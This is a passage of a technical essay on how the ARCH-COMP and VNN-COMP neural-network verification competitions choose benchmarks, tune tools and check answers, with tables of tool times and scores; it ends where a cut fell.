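Docking has just 40 control steps and a linear plant. Sasaki and colleagues attribute its difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the suite. The spacecraft's speed must not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054 × its distance from the target, where speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. A tool that computes the highest speed and the shortest distance in its set separately ignores how they are related, which matters because the starting margin is thin. But the specification can't fully explain CORA's failure, because CORA's computed set explodes regardless of it. The 512 tanh neurons and the 36-metre range in each starting coordinate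 probably contribute.

The navigation benchmark isolates the effect of training, since its two controllers have the same architecture, plant, initial set and specification. The designers trained the standard controller with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the network from individual states, and the robust one by passing whole sets of states through the network. CORA took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one, a factor of 181. CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the robust controller and used 25 boxes instead of 640. JuliaReach could prove the specification only for the robust controller.

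The difficulty of an instance therefore depends partly on the controller, and the effect differs between tools. CORA may have gained the most because the training method works with sets much as CORA's analysis does. A suite of controllers trained for verification would make all the tools look more capable than they are on conventionally trained controllers.

### Who chooses the problems

ARCH-COMP's participants select the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join. Sasaki and colleagues say the choice may suit some tools better than others because of compromises, but they do not say which tools.

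The latest additions date from 2024, when *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2024) introduced navigation and CartPole and changed three other specifications. Members of the CORA team developed the training approach used for the robust navigation controller, and CORA is now the fastest tool on it. CartPole was added the same year that GoTube, which gives statistical guarantees instead of proofs, first competed. GoTube's developers named CartPole as an example of a system their method can handle. GoTube did not take part in 2026, but CartPole is still in the suite. None of this suggests that anyone tried to rig the comparison, since researchers naturally propose problems they already work on, and those problems tend to suit their methods.

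Tool teams participating in VNN-COMP vote formally on its benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and one vote is enough for the extended track. In 2026 every proposal received at least one vote. VNN-COMP (2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks, 29 May for the vote and 30 June for the final tool scripts, so teams had several weeks to adapt their tools to the selected benchmarks.

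Since the voters are also competitors, they might favour problems that suit their own tools. The 2026 results allow a rough check. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, one of them with outside collaborators. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others proportionally fewer. Based on the tables that Ladner and colleagues publish, α,β-CROWN earned 644 of 700 possible points on its own team's benchmarks and all 1,700 points on the other 17. Its first place therefore wasn't due to an advantage on its own team's benchmarks. CORA came eighth on the benchmark that its team proposed.

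The vote is likely to push unusual benchmarks into the extended track, because teams have little reason to vote for problems that their tools cannot read. In 2026, twelve tools scored points in the regular track, but only six did in the extended track.

The file format also limits which benchmarks people can propose. Roy and colleagues point out that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output. Learned database indexes normally use a tree of small networks, in which one network selects the next. The NN4Sys benchmark uses one larger network instead, partly because verifiers did not support the selection step. Four of the six benchmarks in the 2026 extended track are available only in version 2.0, which suggests that the new format is already widening the range of problems.

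### Three years with the same problems

The 12 benchmarks have not changed since 2024. The 2025 edition reused the 2024 benchmarks and hardware (Manzanas Lopez, 2025), and the latest edition reuses the benchmarks again. Sasaki and colleagues give as their reasons that several benchmarks remain open and that a stable suite lets the community track progress.

It does make progress visible. These are the times in seconds for two tools that took part in both 2024 and 2026:

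| Instance | CORA 2024 | CORA 2026 | CROWN-Reach 2024 | CROWN-Reach 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 215 | 33 | 3,465 | 3,466 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 13.9 | 2.3 | 20.7 | 22.5 |
| Navigation, standard controller | no proof | 412 | 130 | 135 |
| TORA, "reach-tanh" | 12.4 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Cruise control | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

CORA became six times as fast on the quadrotor and completed a proof it had not completed before, while CROWN-Reach barely changed. Rewritten libraries cut JuliaReach's time on the less robust double pendulum from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 minutes in 2026. If the benchmarks had changed every year, nobody could have told such improvements from changes in difficulty.

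The drawback of a fixed benchmark set is that developers can adapt their tools to it, and the published times don't show whether an improvement would carry over to a new problem. Some clearly could, such as the recursive splitting that CORA now uses to verify the standard navigation controller, which is a general method. Other choices look specific to one instance. For example, JuliaReach verifies the single pendulum by dividing the initial set into a 3 × 4 grid of unequal boxes, and a different pendulum would need a new grid.

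VNN-COMP partly guards against this with random instances. It asks proposers for a generator that creates instances from a seed (VNN-COMP, 2026). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that teams chose their parameters before the final test sets became public. A new seed typically changes the image or the input region but not the network, so a team can still tailor its tool to the benchmark as a whole.

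ARCH-COMP could combine both approaches by keeping the 12 benchmarks for tracking progress and adding a few variants that the organisers reveal only after the teams have submitted their tools. A variant might shift the quadrotor's initial set or use a controller trained from a different random start. If a tool slowed sharply or its proof failed on a variant that was no harder for other tools, this would suggest that its settings fit the original problem too closely. The organisers would have to simulate each variant first, because shifting the initial set can make a true specification false.

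### Control problems in VNN-COMP

At least five VNN-COMP benchmarks from 2026 have their origin in control. Each leaves out a different part of the closed-loop problem:

| Benchmark | Instances | Question about the network | What it leaves out | Tools that solved every instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | Is the advice acceptable in this region? | The aircraft's motion | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | Is the output close to a linear formula? | The aircraft's motion and the real camera | 9 |
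| cersyve | 12 | Does a safety certificate hold for one step? | The search for a certificate, exact nonlinear physics | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | Does an energy-like function fall? | The drone's exact physics | 2 |
| Cruise control (2026) | 50 | Not described | Not described | 1 |

ACAS Xu is the furthest from a closed loop. Its networks have 300 neurons each and map five measurements to one of five turn advisories. In a typical instance, the tool checks whether a network could give a certain advisory anywhere in a region of inputs. Even if every result is satisfactory, a sequence of acceptable advisories might still lead to a collision. Sheikhi and Bak therefore proposed a closed-loop version to ARCH in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023), but the 2026 suite contains only VerticalCAS, which covers climbing and descending instead of turning.

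LinearizeNN includes an image-based controller, which ARCH-COMP lacks. The controller uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Verifying it for every possible image would be infeasible, so the benchmark connects it to a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers describing the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs and 203,000 parameters. For each instance, the tool must check whether the network's output stays within an error band around a linear formula. This check is a step in the continuous-time method of ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak. A proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it provides little assurance about a real camera in unusual weather.

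The cersyve benchmark uses induction instead. Suppose a region contains no unsafe states, and every state in it leads to a state in the region after one control step. A system that starts there is then safe at every control step, for as long as it runs. The tool only has to analyse one step, so errors don't accumulate over hundreds of steps, but it has to cover a far larger set than ARCH-COMP's small initial boxes. Someone also has to find a suitable region first. In cersyve, a trained network called the certificate defines that region.

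The cersyve benchmark combines the certificate, controller, safety constraint and plant in one ReLU network. Because such a network is piecewise linear, it can only approximate most nonlinear plants, and a proof about it does not automatically apply to the plant's actual equations. The control tasks have two to six state variables. The property holds in six of the 12 instances and is violated in the other six. A violation shows that the certificate is wrong, but the controller may still be safe.

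LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of the small drone mentioned earlier. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, similar to an energy. If the number falls at every step, the drone settles at its target. Each instance covers the states whose number lies between two random limits. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and the next best tool, NNV, solved nine. LSNC-ReLU is among the smallest problems in the competition, with six inputs and a few hundred parameters, but it separates the tools more clearly than most of the image classifiers do.

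Ladner and colleagues give results for the new cruise control set but don't describe it. Its name contains "non-linear", and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, shows why nonlinear questions are useful. Their example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. They first prove, without considering any network, that the car never crashes if its acceleration always obeys certain rules. For instance, it may always brake fully, but it may accelerate only if it could still stop in time. A verifier then checks that the network obeys these rules in every relevant state. The rules are nonlinear because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

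If the check succeeds, the car is safe for a trip of any length, whereas ARCH-COMP's cruise control proof covers five seconds. Teuber and colleagues also proved safety for unlimited time in some VerticalCAS scenarios. The method requires suitable rules that have already been proved for the plant, and a network that breaks these rules may still be safe. Their car model is also simpler than ARCH-COMP's, which includes engine lag, air drag and a lead car that brakes. Still, open-loop tools can contribute a great deal to closed-loop safety when a separate proof establishes which property of the network to check.

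### Scaling, generating and retiring benchmarks

A benchmark cannot show which tool is more capable if every tool solves it or every tool fails it. A family of increasingly difficult instances would avoid this by showing the difficulty at which each tool starts to fail.

The initial set is the easiest quantity to scale. The organisers could shrink all its widths to 1%, 10%, 20% and so on of their original values, and report the largest set on which each tool verifies the specification within a time limit. JuliaReach has already verified the quadrotor at 1%, and CORA has verified CartPole at 40%. Because the sets are nested, a specification that holds on one set also holds on every smaller one.

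Longer time horizons need more care. In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car brakes at about 2 m/s² from 32 m/s, so under the model's equations it would stop after roughly 16 seconds and then start driving backwards. Extending the run to a minute would test the tools on a meaningless problem. Scaling the network is harder still, because the organisers would have to train a new controller for every size, and in the navigation pair a difference in training alone changed the running time by a factor of 181.

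The VNN-COMP benchmark TLLVerifyBench contains randomly generated networks in eight sizes. Five tools solved all 32 of its instances in 2026, so even the largest size no longer distinguishes these five. A benchmark of this kind needs larger networks as the tools improve.

ReluSplitter makes instances harder without changing what the network computes. It targets stable neurons, meaning ReLU neurons whose input is always positive or always negative for the inputs in question. A tool can treat them exactly, without an error band. A simple example illustrates the principle. If a neuron's input z lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU just returns z. But for every z,

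z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

so a network can compute z with two new neurons that both switch at z = 2, in the middle of the range. The result is the same, but a tool that approximates each neuron separately now has two error bands where it had none.

The method has clear advantages for closed-loop benchmarks, where ARCH-COMP has not yet used it. Apart from rounding, a rewritten cruise controller would issue the same commands, so the correct verdict would not change. Any change in a tool's time or verdict would come from the way the network is written. But a controller from ordinary training would rarely contain such artificial pairs of neurons, and developers could adapt a tool to recognise and remove them. The method is also no longer a hard test for the best tools, since α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 ReluSplitter instances in 2026.

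Ladner and colleagues suggest that a benchmark has little value for measuring progress if SuperSimple, the minimal baseline tool, solves almost all of it. This test would drop the malware classification benchmark, where SuperSimple solved 99% of instances. It would keep LinearizeNN, where SuperSimple solved only 25%, even though nine other tools solved every instance. The test therefore misses benchmarks that are hard for a simple tool but easy for established ones. A better rule would also retire a benchmark from the main comparison once most of the established tools solve all of it.

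ARCH-COMP has no such baseline, but the same rule would apply to the ten instances that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all decide. They could remain as an entry test for new tools and a check that updates have not broken anything. The main comparison could instead use problems with the larger networks, richer plants and more demanding specifications that Sasaki and colleagues want to see.

LinearizeNN's taxiing controller would be a good candidate for ARCH-COMP because it would bring in images without adding thousands of inputs. The organisers would have to add equations for the aircraft's motion and decide how the two numbers describing the surroundings may change during a run. Keeping them constant would limit the proof to one unchanging scene. Letting them change at every step would extend it to passing clouds and shadows, but the tools would then have to handle a new disturbance each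 time.

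## Tuning, maturity and who takes part

Even on a well-chosen benchmark, a published time depends on the algorithm, the program that implements it, and the work that experts put into fitting the program to the instance. For example, the algorithm behind JuliaReach's 2026 proof for the less robust double pendulum controller dates from 2021, but the developers rewrote the libraries underneath it before the 2026 competition. They also cut the initial set into 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 boxes and chose an error tolerance of one billionth. With older libraries or a different split, the proof might have taken three times as long or failed.

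### Settings chosen by hand

JuliaReach approximates the plant's motion with Taylor polynomials, and its developers adjust three numbers for this step. The tolerance limits the error, so a smaller value forces the solver to take shorter steps. The other two set the highest power of time and the highest power of the state variables in the polynomials. Sasaki and colleagues list the values for 2026:

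| Instance | Tolerance | Order in time | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking (reduced initial set) | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Quadrotor (reduced initial set) | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Unicycle | 0.1 | 3 | 21 |
| TORA, "remain" | 0.03 | 3 | 240 |
| TORA, "reach" (two controllers) | 0.02 | 3 | 1 |
| Cruise control | 0.001 | 5 | 1 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 0.001 | 3 | 1 |
| Attitude control | 0.0001 | 5 | 1 |
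| Single pendulum | 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 12 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 72 |

The order in the state variables is 1 throughout, but the tolerance varies by a factor of 500 million. Someone with a new controller would have little idea which tolerance to try first.

CROWN-Reach's developers mainly report how they split the initial set. For TORA's "remain" instance, they divided two of the four variables, one into four parts and the other into three, which makes 12 boxes. JuliaReach divides all four variables and has 240 boxes. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach's developers divided each of the three position coordinates into eight parts and the forward speed into two, and left the other two speeds undivided, which makes 1,024 boxes. Dividing each of the six variables into four parts would make 4,096 boxes and, at the same time per box, would take almost four hours instead of one. CROWN-Reach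 also has a branch-and-bound procedure that splits sets further as the analysis requires, but the reported splits are all regular grids, so the developers probably fixed them in advance.

immrax's developers choose between two algorithms, one for cruise control and another for the remaining benchmarks. For the navigation benchmark they also divided the initial set into 15 × 15 regions and switched on an optional component with its own parameter.

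CORA's settings are only in the published code. Its developers report that they "fine-tuned parameters for all benchmarks" to balance precision against computation time. They also describe the verification process as "fully automatic" for most benchmarks, which may mean that it needs no help once someone has tuned it, but a new user would still have to do that tuning.

### 1,400 boxes or twelve

The single pendulum has only two state variables, which makes it a convenient example of how much a split can matter. NNV and JuliaReach both verified it on the same server in 2024 and 2025, and neither team changed its grid. The totals come from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues for 2024 and from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues for 2025:

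| Tool and year | Grid | Boxes | Total time | Time per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV, 2024 | 35 × 40 | 1,400 | 471 s | 0.34 s |
| NNV, 2025 | 35 × 40 | 1,400 | 99 s | 0.07 s |
| JuliaReach, 2024 | 3 × 4 | 12 | 14 s | 1.17 s |
| JuliaReach, 2025 | 3 × 4 | 12 | 11 s | 0.93 s |

In 2025 NNV used 117 times as many boxes as JuliaReach but spent a thirteenth of the time on each, so it took about nine times as long overall. JuliaReach's analysis is evidently slower and more precise per box, but this doesn't show that NNV's method needs 1,400 boxes.

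The initial set is 0.175 radians wide in angle and 0.2 radians per second wide in angular velocity, so each of NNV's boxes measures exactly 0.005 by 0.005. NNV's 4 × 4 × 6 × 4 grid for TORA's sigmoid controller also gives boxes 0.005 wide in every variable. The developers therefore seem to have started from a round number instead of looking for the fewest boxes that would work. If a width of 0.01 had been enough for the pendulum, NNV would have needed 360 boxes and about 26 seconds. At 0.02, it would have needed 90 boxes and about six seconds, less than JuliaReach took. Nobody has published whether NNV's proof succeeds on these coarser grids.

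JuliaReach's twelve boxes are unequal in size, which suggests that its developers put more work into this instance. The ninefold difference therefore reflects both the precision of the two methods and the effort put into the two grids, and the published results don't separate these effects.

NNV's improvement between 2024 and 2025 came from its implementation. Its times fell by factors of 3.5 to 4.7 on the four instances where the team split the initial set. Its times rose slightly on cruise control and TORA's "remain" instance, for which the reports mention no splitting. NNV may have started to analyse several boxes at once, although the report does not mention this. If so, the 0.07 seconds per box is elapsed time, and each box took more computation than that figure suggests.

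### New code for the same method

JuliaReach's 2026 results come close to an experiment on implementation alone. Its developers kept the algorithm, the settings in the table above and the server, but rewrote the libraries for Taylor models. These are the times in seconds:

| Instance | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, "remain" | 184 | 232 | 66 | 3.5 times as fast |
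| Double pendulum, less robust | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 | 2.9 times as fast |
| Single pendulum | 14.0 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 times as fast |
| Unicycle | 36.7 | 16.3 | 7.1 | 2.3 times as fast |
| Attitude control | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 25% slower |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 46% slower |
| Docking (reduced initial set) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 68% slower |

Part of the gain reversed an earlier slowdown. The double pendulum proof had slowed from 25 minutes in 2024 to 40 minutes in 2025, perhaps because of the changes in the Julia compiler. On this instance, the 2026 version is 2.9 times as fast as the 2025 version but 1.8 times as fast as the 2024 version.

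Sasaki and colleagues mention the large speedups but not the three slowdowns. JuliaReach analyses all three slower instances as a single box, but it does the same for cruise control, which became faster. The slowdowns might come from the new code, different library versions or the server.

The rewrite changed the order of the tools. In 2025 JuliaReach was the slowest of three on the unicycle benchmark, with 16.3 seconds against 8.1 for CORA and 10.1 for CROWN-Reach. In 2026 it was the fastest, with 7.1 seconds against 8.0 for CORA and 10.5 for CROWN-Reach. Anyone judging the methods by these times would have preferred polynomial zonotopes to JuliaReach's method in 2025 and the reverse in 2026, although neither method had changed. If new libraries can make a tool 3.5 times as fast, a threefold lead in a results table is weak evidence for a better algorithm.

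Larger gaps in running time are more informative. On TORA's "remain" instance, JuliaReach took 83 times as long as CROWN-Reach before the rewrite and still 23 times as long afterwards. The rewrite did not change the verdicts, and JuliaReach still could not verify the quadrotor or docking benchmarks from the full initial sets, or the standard navigation controller at all. Faster code leaves more time for splitting, but it does not make the computed set for a given box tighter. What a tool can prove without splitting is therefore better evidence about its method than its running time is, as long as its developers have chosen the other settings well.

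### Twelve tools in eight years

The field has also changed almost every year:

| Year | Returning tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | NNV, Sherlock, Verisig |
| 2020 | NNV | OVERT, ReachNN*, VenMAS |
| 2021 | NNV, Verisig | JuliaReach |
| 2022 | JuliaReach, NNV | CORA, POLAR |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | – |
| 2024 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | CROWN-Reach, GoTube |
| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV | immrax |
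| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | – |

Six of the twelve tools took part only once. NNV has the longest record, with seven editions in a row before it dropped out in 2026.

The latest reports don't explain why tools leave. The closest to a stated reason is a remark by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues that participation "consumes time", which they made while explaining why taking part was worthwhile. Sometimes a team continues under another name. The same five researchers wrote the papers on ReachNN* and POLAR, so they had not given up on the problem when ReachNN* disappeared. Elena Botoeva, who co-wrote the paper on VenMAS, now works on Bright, which came seventh in VNN-COMP 2026.

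NNV's absence is harder to explain, because the three Vanderbilt researchers who lead the 2026 ARCH-COMP report also entered NNV in VNN-COMP that summer. Diego Manzanas Lopez, one of the two developers listed for NNV's 2025 entry, did not co-author the 2026 report. A change of staff may have contributed, but this is a guess. NNV's absence does not show that it no longer works on closed loops.

### What an absent tool does to the results

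The average verification time can fall because a slow tool has left the competition. For the robust navigation controller, it fell from 95 seconds across five tools in 2025 to 16 seconds across four in 2026, mainly because NNV, which had taken 405 seconds, was absent in 2026. Of the remaining tools, only immrax became faster, while CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach became slower. Year-to-year comparisons should therefore use only the tools that competed in both years.

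GoTube's departure had the opposite effect. The best results for each benchmark show a decline from 2024 to 2025, although no tool had become less capable. In 2024 GoTube reported "verified" for the quadrotor after 7.9 seconds, while CORA needed 215 and CROWN-Reach 3,465. It was also the only tool to report CartPole as verified from the full initial set, and after it left, CartPole again had no positive result. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair, because GoTube's statistical guarantees hold only with 90% confidence.

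Missing features have a similar effect. In 2019 the organisers replaced ReLU controllers with tanh versions in two instances so that one of the three tools could analyse them. Otherwise that tool would have had fewer results for reasons unrelated to its precision. Tools can even have trouble reading a network, because ONNX files from different frameworks are not fully interchangeable. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report trouble with the docking controller because not every framework supported its input and output transformations.

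The tables often omit the reason for a missing result. NNV's 2024 table lists eight instances as "unknown" after 0.000 seconds, so the team evidently entered the verdict without timing a run. A year later, the team left such instances out of the table and wrote in the text that all of them were unknown because the method was too imprecise. In 2026, CROWN-Reach has no row for docking, and JuliaReach has none for CartPole or the standard navigation controller. The text explains that JuliaReach cannot verify that controller but does not mention the other two gaps. Teams could add separate entries for "not supported", "not attempted" and "attempted without success" with almost no effort. For failed attempts, the table should also give the settings and the time spent.

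Commercial licences affect mainly the comparisons that other people can make. According to the teams' own descriptions in the report by Ladner and colleagues, all of the top seven tools in VNN-COMP 2026 involve licensed software:

- α,β-CROWN (for certain benchmarks), Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright use Gurobi.
- NNV and CORA need MATLAB.
- PyRAT is itself closed-source, although academics can get a free licence.

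The highest-ranked tool without such a requirement is n2v, in eighth place. A company that doesn't buy licences would therefore choose from a very different list. A researcher without MATLAB will probably leave CORA out of a comparison of closed-loop tools, and readers might then assume that the best tool tested is the best available.

### A deliberately simple tool

VNN-COMP has more tools and far more instances than ARCH-COMP, which makes it easier to see what sophisticated methods add. SuperSimple is the baseline tool by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers. It first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to a violation. If this fails, it bounds the network's output once with CROWN and once with a version of CROWN that optimises the bounds. If neither bound proves the property, it returns "unknown".

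The bounds come from auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built. The main difference is that α,β-CROWN then continues with branch and bound, dividing an undecided problem into smaller ones until it can settle each of them. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of what this extra work achieves:

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved by SuperSimple | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA team's image classifiers | 180 | 147 | 152 |
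| ACAS Xu | 186 | 92 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 200 | 33 | 160 |
| Whole regular track | 3,373 | 1,551 | 3,164 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. So a simple search is often enough to falsify a property, while most proofs need a stronger method. On the CORA team's classifiers, the two tools differ by only five instances, so a high score there is little evidence of how well a tool does branch and bound. Hardware also limits the comparison, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor. This may have hurt it on large networks such as the CIFAR-100 classifiers, where it found 33 counterexamples but completed no proofs.

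NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, write that their tool "does not require parameter tuning and works out of the box". It came fourth in the regular track, which suggests that an untuned tool can compete with tuned ones. However, the organisers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, which weakens this evidence.

### Second place after two months

Vibecheck makes it harder to explain results by a tool's maturity. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN and solved 3,108 instances to α,β-CROWN's 3,164. α,β-CROWN's developers have been publishing its core methods since 2018. The Vibecheck team also entered nnenum, which it has developed for years. Nnenum came eleventh, though it supports fewer kinds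 of network and runs without a graphics processor.

Some of Vibecheck's maturity came from existing research. It combines zonotopes, star sets, optimised CROWN-style bounds and other known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". Bak has worked on neural network verification for years and helps to organise VNN-COMP, so he knew which methods to combine. The team could also test every change on public problems with published results; 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names.

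But Vibecheck also did well on a new set of 60 image classification problems, which Kaulen selected partly because α,β-CROWN had struggled with them. Vibecheck solved 33, α,β-CROWN solved 38, and NeuralSAT came third with 20.

Agate, another new tool, finished last with no points. David Shriver, its only developer, describes it as an early implementation and partly blames a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. He has since fixed the bug, so the score is weak evidence about his method. Vibecheck was also new but came second, so a tool's age is a poor substitute for checking how thoroughly its developers have tested it.

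Vanderbilt's two entries, NNV and its newer Python successor n2v, performed differently despite using many of the same set representations. n2v found more counterexamples than NNV (1,045 against 963) but completed far fewer proofs (632 against 1,028). The programming language doesn't explain all of this, because n2v searches for counterexamples with gradients, while NNV samples inputs, and NNV's developers choose a different sequence of methods for each benchmark.

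Vibecheck suggests that writing a competitive program for ARCH-COMP may soon be much easier. "The tool does not support this yet" would then be a weaker excuse for a missing result. But closed-loop verification has no standard problem format and only a few dozen instances to test on, so a programming agent would get much less feedback than it did for Vibecheck.

### The case for expert tuning

There are good reasons to let developers tune their tools. The settings of a sound tool affect how tight its sets are, but not whether they contain the true reachable set. If CORA's developers needed a hundred attempts to find settings that verify the quadrotor, the proof would still be valid. Tuning can turn "unknown" into "verified" only if the specification is true. The best result an expert can get is also the right one to report when the question is whether anyone can prove a controller safe. An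 aircraft manufacturer with a single controller to certify, for example, might be willing to pay for weeks of expert work.

Tuned running times leave out the time spent searching for good settings. Engineers who change their controller every day may have to repeat that search, so the total time from receiving a new problem to obtaining a proof matters more to them than the duration of the final run.

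### Default and tuned tracks

A competition can serve both groups by running each tool twice, once with a single configuration for all instances (the default track) and once with settings that its developers choose for each instance, as they do now (the tuned track). The difference between the two results would show how much the tool's results depend on tuning by its developers. It might be large for JuliaReach, because a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ everywhere would probably make many analyses needlessly slow, while a tolerance of 0.5 might be too coarse for the pendulums. Tools that adapt by themselves, for example by splitting sets only where the analysis is too imprecise, would lose less from using a single configuration.

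In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed a similar "out of the box" comparison, in which participants would leave their settings unchanged and verify benchmarks or specifications they had not seen. ARCH-COMP has since reused the same twelve benchmarks twice, and the 2025 and 2026 reports do not discuss the idea again. VNN-COMP still runs tools with their developers' parameters, but Ladner and colleagues list "the reduction of tool tuning" among their ideas for future editions.

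The unseen problems are essential because a "default" configuration could contain a rule that recognises the quadrotor by its twelve state variables and splits the initial set into exactly the right boxes. Such a rule would satisfy the ban on tuning but would be useless on variants that the organisers reveal only after freezing the settings. The new problems would need to vary in difficulty, since a default track in which every tool returns "unknown" would provide little information.

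A stated tuning budget is easier to introduce. Each team would report how many hours and runs it spent tuning its tool for each instance. The figures would be rough, and nobody could verify them completely, because developers also experiment on their own computers. But ARCH-COMP's server already evaluates every submission automatically, so the organisers could at least publish how often each team submitted its tool before the final version.

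Automated configuration would make tuning effort easier to compare. A separate program tries many settings on training instances, keeps the best ones and tests them on new instances. Every tool gets the same computing time for this search, and no expert has to intervene. Kaulen and Holger Hoos (2026) have begun to study the approach for α,β-CROWN. For closed-loop tools the search could be slow, since a hundred trials of JuliaReach on the double pendulum at 14 minutes each would take about 23 hours. ARCH-COMP also has too few instances to train on, although variants with shifted initial sets could help. A configurator can only adjust the settings that a tool exposes, so it could not have produced the custom code that the CORA and JuliaReach teams use for VerticalCAS.

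None of these measures separates an algorithm from its implementation. That takes an ablation, in which researchers change one part of a program and keep the rest the same. For closed loops, they could build one program with a single plant solver and splitting procedure, then swap only the method that carries sets through the network. They could then compare zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and CROWN's linear bounds on the same boxes. The main risk is that a reimplemented method may be worse than the original. The original developers should therefore review the code, and the new version should first reproduce their published proofs with the same number of boxes. Until recently, few groups could have justified rewriting several tools for one comparison, but Vibecheck suggests that the work may now take months rather than years.

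## Whether the answers are correct

Comparing running times makes sense only for tools whose answers are correct. A program that printed "verified" without reading the problem would be the fastest tool in ARCH-COMP, and it would usually be right. Excluding VerticalCAS, the tools in 2026 settled 13 instances for the full initial set, and the specification holds in 11 of them. The program would be wrong only on the airplane and one of the double pendulum controllers. A false "verified" is the hardest error to notice, because tools usually don't output their proofs, whereas anyone can replay a counterexample.

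### Why agreement is weak evidence

VNN-COMP counts a "verified" answer as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so an answer can count as correct without a proof. For example, SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the network's highest and lowest outputs, and reports "verified" if the extremes it found satisfy the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" because the true extremes may lie further out. In the results that Ladner and colleagues publish for 2026, 204 of SobolBox's "verified" answers count as correct.

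The results for ViT, a set of 200 image classification problems, raise more serious doubts. A tool called Act reported "verified" for all 200, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123 and Vibecheck for 111. The program that always prints "verified" would have tied with Act for first place. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, by contrast, Act proved only 35 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ViT leaves out most of the images for which an attack finds a counterexample, and its designers warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

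This doesn't prove that Act is wrong, but another verifier, Marabou, also "verified" all of ViT in 2023, and that result later turned out to be unsound, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Marabou passed part of the problem to Gurobi. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Gurobi could return "Infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, on problems where they expected one.

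Agreement between tools is better evidence if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, SuperSimple and the closed-loop tool CROWN-Reach all compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so one bug in it could affect all four. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach have less in common, since they represent sets differently and use different solvers for the plant. When all three verify an ARCH-COMP instance, their agreement is unlikely to be due to a coding error. But they could still agree on a wrong answer if the benchmark's files contained a mistake, or if all three ignored the same source of error.

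### How VNN-COMP checks a counterexample

For a network on its own, a counterexample is a list of input values. Checking it takes one run of the network, but the result can depend on the computer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for instance, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Two programs that sum a layer in different orders can therefore get results on opposite sides of the specification's limit when an output is very close to it. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine but not on another.

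Earlier competitions allowed for this with a small tolerance, which created a different problem. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input ranges from 0 to 1, and the output must stay below 1.0000005. The specification holds, and a sound tool can prove it. But with a tolerance of one millionth, the input 1 counts as a counterexample, because its output is only half a millionth below the limit. The tolerance therefore changes the correct answer from "verified" to "falsified".

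Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 answers both ways. The numbers of incorrect answers were:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For each tool, the number of accepted "verified" answers fell by exactly as much as the number of incorrect answers rose. The tolerance therefore changed the scoring of 382 of SobolBox's "verified" answers from correct to incorrect. Since SobolBox does not compute proofs, many of these may have been real errors. The other four tools compute proofs, so some of their newly incorrect answers may have been correct for the original specification.

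The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ignore the output that the tool reports and recompute it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on the CPU of the machine type that the team chose. There are four possible outcomes:

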